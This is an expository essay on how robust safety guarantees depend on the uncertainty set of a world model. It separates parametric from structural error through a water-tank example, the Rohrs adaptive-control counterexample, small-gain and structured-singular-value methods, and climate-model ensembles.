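# Parametric and structural error in world models for robust safety guarantees

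## What a robust guarantee covers, and two ways a model can be wrong

A robust safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that a system will stay within acceptable limits in every one of a range of possible worlds, not only in the one its designers think most likely. Control engineers and operations researchers have worked with such guarantees for decades. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces one branch of the subject to 1973, when Soyster proposed that a planner who does not know a number should choose the plan with the best worst-case result over a stated set of possible values, rather than guess the number.

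The weak point of a robust guarantee is the range of worlds it covers, which designers usually produce by varying the numbers in one model. If the model is wrong in some other way, such as omitting a variable or reversing cause and effect, the real world can lie outside that range. The proof may then be correct but not apply to the real world.

Guaranteed-safe AI, a recent use of the idea, is a family of proposals in which a verifier certifies that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name, and its vocabulary also suits the older fields. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions change its surroundings, including the variables, mechanisms and probabilities involved. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The uncertainty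 set is the collection of models, or of probability distributions, over which the guarantee must hold.

### A tank and its guarantee

Take a water tank that supplies a town. Each hour an operator chooses how much water to let in, and the town draws some out:

next level = level + inflow − demand

The tank overflows above 100, so the safety specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The operator cannot know the coming hour's demand, but estimates from the records that it will be between 2 and 4. The uncertainty set contains one model for each demand in that interval.

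The dangerous case is low demand, because less water leaves. At level 95, with demand at its minimum of 2, an inflow of 7 brings the tank to exactly 100, so the robust rule allows an inflow of at most 7. At any level, the maximum inflow is 100 minus the level, plus the minimum demand of 2. As long as demand stays in its interval, following this rule keeps the tank at or below 100 and always leaves some permitted inflow (up to 2 at level 100), so the guarantee carries over from one hour to the next.

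In general form, a policy π has a robust guarantee with bound ε over an uncertainty set 𝓜 when

P(harm | π, M) ≤ ε for every model M in 𝓜.

The policy is chosen first, without knowing which model in 𝓜 is true, so the same policy has to be good enough under all of them. For the tank, ε is zero because no demand between 2 and 4 causes an overflow. The formula does not cover any model M outside 𝓜.

### Wrong numbers and wrong structure

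A model has a parametric error when it has the right variables and mechanisms but wrong numerical values. The tank model has a parametric error if the town's demand sometimes drops to 1.5 on quiet nights that the records missed. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) write such a model as a law f_θ, where θ stands for the uncertain numbers. In their running example, a pendulum, these are the damping and the ratio of gravity to length. They point out that a wrong θ pushes the prediction the same way at every instant, so the bias accumulates. Near certain critical values of θ, it even becomes unclear whether the system will settle down, cycle or turn chaotic. As observations accumulate, the estimate converges to the true θ, provided the true law belongs to the family of laws f_θ.

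That proviso, called realizability, assumes that the truth, or a true partial description of it, is among the hypotheses under consideration. When it fails, every model under consideration is wrong. This is called misspecification, and economists have developed decision rules specifically for this case.

*Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with a purely parametric uncertainty set. ("Structural" here is the econometric term for a model built from economic theory and is unrelated to structural error.) A government must choose between two policies, one with benefit e^θ and the other with benefit 29.08 − 3θ. The best estimate of θ is 3, where both policies yield about 20, but the data are consistent with values from 1.76 to 4.23. Over that interval the exponential policy could yield as little as 5.8, while the linear one never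 falls below about 16.4, so a government that chooses by the worst case takes the linear policy. The 16.4 bound covers every θ in the interval, but only if the policy's benefit really is linear in θ. If the true benefit dropped sharply at high θ, varying θ in the formula would not reveal it. Eisenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that models are often misspecified, but they address only uncertainty about the parameters.

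A model has a structural error when it lacks a variable or mechanism, or has the wrong causal relations, so that no choice of parameters can make it correct. A model of the tank can have parametric or structural errors.

Rain is a missing variable. Suppose the tank is open at the top and a shower adds 1 unit. With the level at 95, the operator lets in the permitted 7 units. Demand is 2, well within the recorded range, and the level reaches 95 + 7 + 1 − 2 = 101.

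As an example of a wrong causal relation, suppose the pipe filling the tank also runs past some of the houses. When the operator opens it wide, those households take water straight from the pipe and draw less from the tank. Demand on the tank therefore falls when inflow rises, but in the model the two are independent. The records were accurate but came from hours when the inflow was 3 or 4. An inflow of 7 pushes demand down to 1, and the level again reaches 101.

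The model might omit a mechanism, such as an outlet valve that sticks shut for an hour whenever the level is above 94. With no outflow, the level would rise from 95 to 102.

Sale and colleagues give a similar list for dynamical systems in general. It includes a missing state variable, a law of the wrong mathematical form (such as a straight line for a curved relationship), the wrong type of dynamics (such as a model without memory for a process that has delays), and errors about the measuring instruments. They think the question of which model is right "cannot be answered from inside any single model", and that more data will not answer it either. The claim about more data seems a little strong, because an operator who reads 101 off the gauge has learned that something is missing, though not what.

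In the rain case, demand did lie between 2 and 4, so the interval for demand was correct and would pass any statistical check against the demand records. The position paper *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that common measures of ignorance are relative to a chosen class of models, and that a single well-calibrated interval can mislead by suggesting that the model needs only better estimates, even when the real gap is in its structure.

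### Covering a structural error with a wider set

The operator can account for rain by widening the demand interval, without modelling rain itself. If the interval runs from 1 to 4 instead of from 2 to 4, the worst case at level 95 is a demand of 1, and the highest permitted inflow drops from 7 to 6. If 1 unit of rain then falls while the town draws 2, the level reaches 95 + 6 + 1 − 2 = 100, and the guarantee holds. The wider interval also covers the houses along the pipe, as long as their demand on the tank never falls below 1. Covering the sticking valve requires an interval that starts at 0, which lowers the highest permitted inflow to 5.

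This works because rain, pipe and valve all affect the safety specification through the same quantity, the change in the level. A set that allows for every change within some band does not need to contain the reason for the change. Sale and colleagues describe a general form of this method, in which the modeller writes a differential inclusion. This gives a set of possible rates of change for each state, where an ordinary equation would give one exact rate. The calculation then yields a set of states that the system might reach, instead of a single path. It covers any law whose rates stay within the sets, whatever the law's form. A model of this kind can be what the definition of realizability calls "a true partial description". For example, "The tank loses between 1 and 4 units an hour, apart from the inflow" can be true of a rainy town even though it leaves out the rain.

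Widening the inflow interval has drawbacks beyond the lower inflow it allows. With demand set at 1, the model gets the level right but describes households drawing 1 unit when they drew 2. This is harmless while the specification concerns only the level. If the operator also had to guarantee the town's supply, the widened model would trigger false alarms about a shortage. The wider interval is still an assumption. It does not cover a storm that adds 3 units, just as the interval from 2 to 4 did not cover the shower.

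Modellers who can name the rival structures can list them instead. The climate-policy study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds its models from interchangeable modules: five for the economy and population, two for the climate, two for the cost of cutting emissions and six for damages. That makes up to 120 combinations, most with uncertain parameters of their own. Unlike a list, a band also covers structures nobody has named, as long as their effects are small enough.

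### Credal sets and the worst-case expectation

Uncertainty sets may also contain probability distributions. The reason for wanting more than one distribution is that a single one cannot separate ignorance from knowledge of chance. Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, use a roulette wheel. A gambler who knows nothing about the wheel and a gambler who suspects a bias may both end up giving every number nearly the same probability, though their states of knowledge differ. (They grant that a hierarchy of priors can capture some of the difference.)

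Economists call uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight's work of 1921, when the possibilities have no probabilities attached to them. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and it expresses this uncertainty by leaving the choice of distribution open. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of any two members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a definite opinion and the whole committee represents the state of belief.

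For example, suppose the tank either overflows in the next hour, which costs 1,000 in flood damage, or does not, which costs nothing. The probability of overflow, p, determines the distribution over these outcomes. If the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the expected cost, 1,000p, lies between 10 and 50. The worst-case expectation is the least favourable expected value over all distributions in the set, here 50. Under the worst-case rule, the operator should therefore rent an overflow basin if one is available for 30. An operator who settled on p = 0.02 would expect damage of 20 and decline.

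Expected cost is linear in p, so its worst value is always at an end of the interval, and adding mixtures to the set never makes the worst case worse. The same principle holds with more outcomes, though the calculation is longer. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) includes the case where each outcome's probability has its own lower and upper bound. Finding the worst distribution is then a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

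Plenty of people choose in roughly this way. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies that it is less likely. The worst-case expectation fits both. For a prize of 1, it is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

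### The set of all distributions

Letting p range from 0 to 1 avoids misspecification, because the credal set then contains the true distribution whatever it is, which is all realizability requires. But the set also contains the distribution under which overflow is certain, so the worst-case expectation is 1,000, the full loss from the flood. Kuhn and colleagues state the general result that when the set holds every distribution on the possible outcomes, the worst-case expected loss is the loss in the worst outcome. A guarantee over this set therefore uses no information about how likely each outcome is.

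If a set of probabilities for a claim spans the whole interval from 0 to 1, inconclusive evidence cannot narrow it, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia. Evidence moves every probability strictly between 0 and 1, but those at 0 and 1 stay fixed, and after any inconclusive observation the ones in between still fill the whole interval. The statistician Peter Walley, whom the encyclopedia quotes, was not troubled by this. He considered such sets "rather trivial models", suitable for complete ignorance but not much use in practice.

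A guarantee can improve on the worst outcome only by ruling out some distributions. Suppose the tank is at level 95 and the operator wants an inflow of 8, so the tank overflows whenever demand is below 3. If we know only that demand lies between 2 and 4, the worst-case probability of overflow is 1. Now suppose we also know that demand averages 3.5. The gap between demand and its maximum of 4 is never negative and averages 0.5, and an overflow needs a gap of more than 1. Markov's inequality, which Kuhn and colleagues treat as the solution to a worst-case problem of this kind, caps the probability of such a gap at one half. Knowing the average halves the bound, but the bound now depends on that average being correct. The designer has to choose how many distributions to guard against, from a single one to all of them, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors outside that set.

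### Outcomes with no place in the model

Now suppose farm chemicals seep into the tank but the level stays at 95. The town drinks the water and people fall ill, yet every statement about the hour that can be expressed in the tank model remains true.

A model's outcome space is the set of results it can describe, which for the tank is the set of water levels. Widening the demand interval adds more ways for the level to move, and allowing all distributions over levels adds every remaining way. Contamination is not a water level, so none of these distributions gives it a probability, not even zero. A wider set of distributions over the same outcomes can therefore represent some structural errors, such as omitting rain, but not those that involve outcomes the model cannot describe, such as contamination.

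People behave differently when they assign an event no probability than when they assign it probability zero. Someone who gives contamination probability zero gives clean water probability one, and would bet accordingly. By contrast, Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, shows that a person is unaware of an event exactly when their choices give no weight to either the event or its negation.

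Credal sets do not help with this, because they assume the list of outcomes is complete. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines the basic set of possibilities as exhaustive, which is known as the closed-world assumption. According to i2Insights' *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, Knightian uncertainty also assumes that the decision maker knows everything that could happen, whether the probabilities are known or vague. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (2013) explains that whoever draws up the list implicitly, and perhaps wrongly, accepts that the truth is on it, and that every later judgement is conditional on that. On this reading, the robust guarantee is implicitly that the probability of harm is at most ε, given that nothing happens that the model cannot describe.

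The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this predicament limited awareness. In one of their examples, a conservationist must decide whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The decision table has two states of the world, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. The worst outcome in the table is a thriving cactus and some wasted money. The table omits the possibility that the moth eats native plants, so even a conservationist who plans for the worst outcome listed would overlook that risk. The example follows a real episode in Australia in the 1920s, when the moth succeeded in controlling the cactus, though other species introduced there had worse results.

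### How the model is written

These boundaries depend partly on how the modeller describes the tank. Suppose the modeller had called the uncertain quantity "net loss" instead of "demand" and put it between 2 and 4. Rain would then be part of the net loss rather than a missing variable, and a value of 1 would be a parametric error because it falls outside the interval. Practice in applied modelling reflects this. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) follows a convention that classes uncertainties as parametric if they come in with the input data and structural if they come in with the modeller's design choices.

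Obłój and Wiesel (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Portfolio Maximisation and Marginal Utility Pricing*, discuss a related distinction in economics between not knowing which model in a class is true and not knowing which class to use. They concede that the distinction "may appear artificial", because a large enough class turns the second problem into the first. Their own class is very large. It includes every distribution of asset price changes within a small distance of a baseline, without restriction to any family of formulas. But these are all distributions over price changes, in a space fixed at the outset. Enlarging the distance therefore can't bring in a day on which the exchange never opens, because such a day has no price change to record.

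Even that boundary moves if the modeller redefines the outcomes. If the tank has only two, "acceptable hour" and "unacceptable hour", the second covers contamination and every other harm nobody thought of. Steele and Stefánsson call such an outcome a catch-all. The difficulty is then assigning it a probability. Claiming that unacceptable hours have a probability of at most 0.01 requires grounds for bounding harms that no one has listed, and demand records supply none. Without such grounds, the interval has to run from 0 to 1, and the worst case is an unacceptable hour at any inflow, including zero.

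## Adaptive controllers and unmodelled dynamics

An adaptive controller corrects parametric error while it runs. The engineer specifies the form of the plant (the system being controlled, such as an aircraft or a boiler) but not its parameter values, and adds a rule that adjusts the controller's settings in response to the measured error. By about 1980 several groups had proved that such controllers are stable, meaning that every signal stays bounded and the output comes to follow its target, whatever the plant's true parameter values.

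The proofs covered infinitely many plants, but all of one form. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) point out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the proofs assumed an upper limit on the number of the plant's poles and exact knowledge of its relative degree. The number of poles, or order, is the number of internal quantities, such as a speed or a temperature, that evolve at their own pace. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, and the higher it is, the more gradually the output begins to respond to a sudden change of input. Together these assumptions amount to realizability, meaning that the true plant belongs to the family whose parameters the controller tunes. Rohrs and colleagues call this unrealistic because every physical system has fast parts that no practical model includes. Engineers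 call these parts unmodelled dynamics and often omit them on purpose to keep the controller simple.

### A model with no dangerous gain

The model in their test case is 2/(s+1). Here s stands for taking the rate of change, so the output y and the input u obey

rate of change of y = −y + 2u

The simplest controller has a fixed gain k and sets u = k(r − y), where r is the command. Any deviation then decays at the rate 1 + 2k, so the loop is stable for every positive k, and a higher gain only makes it faster. If 1 and 2 are replaced by any positive numbers a and b, the rate becomes a + bk, which is still positive. Every positive gain would therefore pass a worst-case stability test over all positive a and b.

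The plant in the simulations has a further factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). For a constant input this factor equals 1, and its own transients fade within a fraction of a second, so slow tests give almost no sign of it. The behaviour of the loop now depends on the roots of

(s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 458k = s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k

A steady oscillation at frequency ω corresponds to a root s = iω. Substituting this root and setting the imaginary part to zero gives ω² = 259, so ω is about 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles a second. Setting the real part to zero gives 31 × 259 = 229 + 458k, so k is about 17.03. Disturbances die out below that gain and cause growing oscillations above it.

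At 16.1 radians per second the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error it should oppose. No first-order plant with positive a and b reaches that lag at any frequency. Leaving out the dynamics that cause it is therefore a structural error, and widening the parameter intervals does not reveal it.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues gave this plant to an adaptive controller with two adjustable gains, one on the command and one on the fed-back output. The target behaviour was 3/(s+3). A feedback gain of 1 and a command gain of 1.5 would achieve the target exactly if the model were true, and the true plant is also stable at those values. The feedback gain started at 0.65, far below the limit of 17, and the command gain started at 1.14.

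| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | 3 | unstable within 1,120 seconds |

The trouble comes from the adaptation rule, which changes the feedback gain at a rate proportional to the output times the error. Suppose both contain a ripple of the same frequency. The product of sin ωt and sin(ωt + φ) is

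½ cos φ − ½ cos(2ωt + φ)

The first term is constant, so unless it is zero, the feedback gain drifts for as long as the ripple lasts. Rohrs and colleagues prove that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain as an operator, meaning that no fixed multiple of the error's size bounds the size of the mechanism's output.

With the disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle while the feedback gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable, so watching only the output would have given little warning. At 16.1 radians per second, the ripple also reinforces itself around the loop. In the first run, the loop became unstable while the gains were still at values that would have been safe if held fixed.

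The earlier proofs had ruled this out with the assumption that the controlled loop lags by no more than a quarter of a cycle at any frequency. A first-order plant satisfies this assumption however large the gains become, but the extra factor increases the lag to half a cycle and beyond.

An earlier version of the 1985 paper, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), reports instability from disturbances of a few millionths. The 1985 runs, with disturbances from 0.1 to 3, are safer evidence. According to the 1985 paper, the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance, so cutting the constant disturbance from 3 to the 0.000003 used in 1982 would lengthen a run of about a thousand seconds to about thirty million years. The 1982 paper concludes that the algorithms could not be "considered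 as serious practical alternatives" to other methods, but the 1985 paper accepts them where engineers have a stable backup controller or some other "safety net".

### Bounding what the model leaves out

Robust control, a separate branch of the field, keeps the controller fixed and enlarges the uncertainty set instead. The engineer writes the true plant as

true plant = model × (1 + Δ)

where Δ is an unknown operator, that is, some rule that turns one signal into another. The engineer does not say what Δ consists of, only how strongly it can amplify a sinusoid at each frequency:

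|Δ(iω)| ≤ ℓ(ω) for every ω

This is a norm-bounded description of unmodelled dynamics. The set contains plants with three poles and plants with thirty, as long as their deviation from the model stays below the curve ℓ. The description bounds the effect of unmodelled mechanisms, just as the band of possible level changes did for the water tank.

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, gives a condition for stability. If two stable systems form a loop and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable, because a signal returns smaller from every trip around it. Here one system is Δ and the other is the rest of the loop as it appears from Δ's two ends, which works out at 2k/(s + 1 + 2k), apart from its sign. The condition is

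2k ℓ(ω) / √((1 + 2k)² + ω²) < 1 for every ω

For the Rohrs plant, Δ is the omitted factor minus 1. Its size is close to zero for slow signals, rises to a peak of about 1.16 near 21 radians per second, and then falls towards 1. With ℓ equal to that size, the condition holds for k up to about 17.02, and the true limit is 17.03. So the test detects a danger that no parameter interval revealed, using only the size of Δ.

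The close agreement is particular to this example. The theorem does not account for the timing of Δ's response, which in this loop is almost as bad as possible at the frequency that matters. Engineers also rarely know the exact size of what they left out. If ℓ is 20 per cent too high at every frequency, the permitted gain drops to about 8.7. If the engineer uses the peak of 1.16 as the bound at every frequency, it drops to about 3.2, because that bound does not reflect the model's accuracy for slow signals.

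Whenever the condition fails, some stable linear operator that satisfies the bound makes the loop unstable, so even a better theorem could not recover the lost gain without more information.

### Several omissions at once

A machine may have one omission in its actuator and another in its sensor. The small-gain test can treat the two as a single large unknown, but that unknown then includes operators that carry signals directly from one omission to the other, which the machine may have no means of doing. In 1982 John Doyle introduced the structured singular value to remove this source of pessimism. For a matrix M that describes the known part of the loop at one frequency,

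μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ that makes I − MΔ singular)

A permitted Δ has one block for each omission and zeros elsewhere. If no permitted Δ makes the matrix singular, μ is zero. If the known part is stable and each omission has size at most 1, the loop is stable for all such omissions exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

Suppose the known part passes signals from the first omission to the second with a gain of 10 and passes nothing back. The two omissions cannot form a loop with each other, so μ is zero, but the design fails the ordinary test because of the gain of 10. Computing μ exactly is intractable for large problems, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

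In control theory, the "structured" in "structured uncertainty" refers to the pattern of blocks. Structured uncertainty is often parametric error in a few numbers, and the term does not mean structural error. A bounded operator of unknown form, which can represent a missing mechanism, is called "unstructured uncertainty".

### Conditions of the small-gain guarantee

Someone still has to supply ℓ. At low frequencies, an engineer can estimate it by feeding sinusoids into the plant and comparing its response with the model's. At high frequencies, the response is faint and the estimate depends more on judgement, though Rohrs and colleagues assume that a bound on gain is available there even when the lag is unknown.

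Small errors in the curve can matter. Suppose k is 15 and the plant also has a delay of 5 milliseconds that ℓ omits. The delay increases the size of Δ by only about 3 per cent near 15 radians per second, but it makes the loop unstable.

The omitted part must also be stable, and its size doesn't show whether it is. Replacing the omitted factor in the Rohrs plant with 229/(s² − 30s + 229) leaves the size of Δ unchanged at every frequency, so Δ passes the same test. But the closed loop's characteristic polynomial becomes s³ − 29s² + 199s + 229 + 458k, and its negative coefficient means that no positive gain k makes the loop stable.

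Finally, the theorem's frequency-by-frequency bound applies only to linear operators that do not change with time. Versions for nonlinear and time-varying operators exist, but they too require a finite gain. An actuator that jams half open has no finite gain, because it still produces an output when its input is zero. The guarantee also covers only the signals in the loop, so it does not rule out an overheating motor.

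### Replies from adaptive control

Karl Johan Åström, who co-invented one of the algorithms criticised in the 1985 paper by Rohrs and colleagues, blamed the command signal in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant command can determine only one number, but the controller was tuning two gains, so a disturbance could move them along a curve of equally good pairs. A sufficiently strong and slow sinusoid determines both gains. If the command is uninformative, the engineer can follow the rule "don't fit a model to bad data" by adding a test signal or switching the adaptation off.

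Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative signals help, but not that they solve the problem. The sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second is informative by the usual measure but still destabilised the system. They wrote that even a good signal may offset only an extremely small modelling error. Rohrs and Stein later worked with Åström on *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

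Bar-Kana (1990), in *Rohrs examples and robustness of simple adaptive control*, argued that the instability in the Rohrs counterexample need not come from unmodelled dynamics, and that certain low-order adaptive controllers stay stable over the same range of gains as fixed ones. In the Rohrs plant, though, that range has an upper limit only because of the factor omitted from the model. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, says the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms" and places it among failures that theorists have since explained and learned to avoid.

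The general warning has held up better than the attempt at disqualification. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1989) gives his own example, in which analysis of the ideal case ranks two adaptation rules in the wrong order. The controller must find a single gain whose correct value is 1. When the model is right, the newer rule is stable however fast it adapts and the older one is not, so the newer seems the obvious choice. Åström then adds a factor that the model omits, 16/(s + 16), and a sinusoidal command. At 3.9 radians per second, the gain settles at 1.059 under the older rule and 21.5 under the newer. At 4.1 radians per second, the newer rule is unstable.

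Industry kept using adaptive controllers, generally with extra information from the user. Åström cites a hemodialysis system with more than 4,000 units in operation as an example of a special-purpose design. In such cases, engineers know the plant well enough beforehand to build safeguards around the adaptation.

Theorists modified the adaptation rules. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is too small to be informative. Leakage continually pulls the gains back towards a chosen value, which counteracts drift. Projection keeps the gains within a fixed range. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) applied projection to the Rohrs plant. They adapted only the feedback gain and capped it at 16.7, just under the limit of 17.03. With the command from Rohrs and colleagues' first run, the gain took about 1,380 seconds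 to get near the cap and then stayed there. All signals remained finite, whereas without the cap the system was unstable.

Hussain and colleagues prove that the signals stay bounded for any command and any starting state of the plant, but only for a stated class of stable omitted dynamics. They had to know what the model left out to choose the value 16.7. Their guarantee is also weaker than that of the 1980 proofs, because signals can stay bounded without following the target. In simulation, the system went into a permanent cycle under a constant command of 10.

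The cap also has to be high enough for the controller to handle every plant in the parameter interval, yet low enough for the omitted dynamics to stay harmless, so a wider interval leaves less room for structural error. A more general result has the same weakness. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), Cusumano and Poolla showed in 1988 how to design adaptive controllers with finite gain, which the small-gain theorem requires, but their bounds on that gain grow so fast with the parameter uncertainty that they guarantee only negligible robustness.

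Recent theory extends to much richer models but keeps a condition of the same kind. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, lets the model be any of a broad class of nonlinear functions with d unknown parameters, including common neural networks. The unmodelled term may take any form as long as its size never exceeds

δ × (1 + size of recent outputs + size of recent inputs)

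If δ is below a threshold, the system remains stable. In the long run, the average squared tracking error exceeds the unavoidable noise level by at most a constant times δ^(4/(d+2)). When δ is zero, this excess vanishes and Li recovers the ideal result.

That exponent makes the bound weak for large models. With 10 parameters, δ has to fall eightfold to halve the bound on the residue. With 998, which is few for a neural network, halving δ lowers the bound by only about 0.3 per cent. The true error may be much smaller than the bound. A larger network can also reduce δ by fitting the plant more closely. But Li warns that a larger network may also lower the threshold that δ has to meet, and leaves open how that threshold depends on the network's design.

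## Climate models: varying the parameters and varying the model

A control engineer can feed a test signal into a plant and measure how far its response departs from the model's prediction. Climate scientists can't double the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as a test, so they study model error by running many models and comparing the results. They can vary the parameters within one model or vary the model itself, which lets them study parametric and structural error separately. Climate modelling is also the kind of scientific modelling that interests ARIA, a British funder of research on guaranteed-safe AI.

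A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, often more than a hundred kilometres wide, and solves equations of physics for each. It represents smaller processes, such as cloud formation, with approximate formulas that contain adjustable numbers, called parameters. A perturbed-parameter ensemble is a set of runs of one model with different parameter values. A multi-model ensemble is a set of runs of different models, which separate teams have built, usually tuning each to a single set of parameter values.

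### One model, many settings

*The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* (Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to two experiments published in 2004 and 2005. Both estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles.

For the 2004 experiment, a team at the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre asked modelling experts to choose 29 of the roughly 100 parameters in its atmospheric model and to give each a plausible range. The team changed the parameters one at a time, producing 53 versions of the model. It then estimated the results for four million combinations by assuming that the separate effects add up. After giving more weight to versions that reproduced the present climate well, the team put climate sensitivity between 2.4 and 5.4°C with 90 per cent probability. It described its range of predictions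 as a lower limit, because all the versions had the same resolution, processes and basic assumptions.

Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (2005), varied only six parameters of a closely related model, but changed several at once. They analysed 2,578 runs from volunteers' home computers, covering 414 versions of the model with sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5°C. Every version kept in the analysis matched present-day observations about as well as other leading models did. Adding up the effects of changing each parameter separately, as the 2004 team had done, tended to underestimate sensitivity.

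The top of that range depended heavily on the decision to vary one parameter, which controls how fast rising air mixes with its surroundings. About 4 per cent of versions had a sensitivity above 8°C, but none did once Stainforth and colleagues left out the versions that changed this parameter. A planner guarding against the worst case in this ensemble would therefore have been guarding against a value that depended on that decision. Later evidence has made the highest values much less plausible. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, using several lines of evidence, gave 2 to 5°C as the very likely range.

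### Comparing the two kinds of ensemble

Varying the parameters of one model can produce as wide a spread as comparing many models. Before weighting, the 2004 experiment gave a range of 1.9 to 5.3°C, slightly wider than the 2.0 to 5.1°C range from 15 models built at different centres. Carslaw and colleagues cite more recent cases for clouds and for aerosols, the fine particles suspended in the air.

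A single-model ensemble and a multi-model ensemble can agree on the range of one quantity and differ on much else, so such agreement does not show that varying parameters can replace varying structure. In tests on nine variables of the present climate, the observations often lay outside the range of a single-model ensemble but generally within the range of multi-model ensembles. Single-model ensembles frequently missed sea-level pressure, perhaps partly because modellers had rarely varied the parameters that govern the motion of the air. Some of these misses could therefore reflect parametric rather than structural error.

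Multi-model ensembles, by contrast, include few parameter settings for each model, because each team usually submits only its preferred one. Carslaw and colleagues give the example of MIROC3, a Japanese model whose submitted version had a climate sensitivity at the bottom of the 4 to 10°C range that its other settings produced. As a result, the multi-model range looked narrower than the modellers' own evidence justified.

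Varying the parameters in more than one model separates parametric from structural error better than either method alone. In *Structural and Parametric Contributions to Aerosol Effective Radiative Forcing Uncertainty*, Svenhag, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) applied the same parameter ranges to two models and compared how aerosols changed each model's energy balance. The responses differed systematically, and since the parameter changes were the same, the difference must come from elsewhere in the models. These are early results, and two models are a small sample of the possible structures.

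### What no setting could reproduce

The clearest evidence of structural error comes from a failed search through a model's parameter settings. In *Detection of potential structural deficiencies in a global aerosol model*, Prévost, Regayre and colleagues (2026) ran a British model 221 times, varying 37 parameters. They then trained an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, to predict its results for a million combinations of parameter values.

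Prévost and colleagues compared the predictions with measurements of sulfate particles over Europe in January 2017. For each region, they kept the 5,000 parameter settings closest to the measurements. No setting made the list for both Western Europe and Northern Europe. Most settings gave too little sulfate in the west and too much in the north, and adjusting the parameters raised or lowered sulfate in both regions together. When they relaxed the criteria until some settings qualified for both regions, the compromise made the model worse on most variables.

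One possible cause of the mismatch was the acidity of cloud droplets, which the model sets to a single value worldwide. But letting acidity respond to local pollution would probably increase the mismatch, so Prévost and colleagues recommend more detailed chemistry instead. They also acknowledge that measurement error, emulator error or a parameter nobody varied could explain a failed search. A successful search is weak evidence too, since a model can match the data through errors that cancel out. Carslaw and colleagues mention several settings of one American model that fitted the present climate but simulated very different warming over the past century or so.

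### Errors that the models share

A multi-model ensemble includes models from whichever teams take part. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that modellers have no agreed criteria for excluding any of these models. The ensemble therefore contains the model structures that are available, and nobody designed it to cover all the possible ones.

The models on the list are also related. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature and rainfall. Models fell close together if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found the same pattern in the next generation. Most of the new models were close descendants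 of old ones, and some teams had exchanged code. Kuma and colleagues (2022) warn in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that this dependence can bias statistics computed from the whole ensemble.

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. If n models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

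n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9.

Models can share an error without sharing code, because their builders face the same limits. For three generations, many climate models have produced a second band of heavy tropical rain south of the equator in the Pacific, where the observed band is much weaker. The models' grids are too coarse to simulate individual storms, so all of the models approximate them. Most standard projections also hold the great ice sheets fixed.

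Shared errors affect a worst-case guarantee differently from an average. The models in a worst-case analysis need not be independent, because one good model is enough to include the truth even if the other thirty are copies of a bad one. But if every model holds the ice sheets fixed, none of them represents the consequences of a collapse, and adding more models of the same kind does not help. Economists have proposed decision rules that also consider models outside the list, with a penalty for their distance from it.

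### A term for the discrepancy

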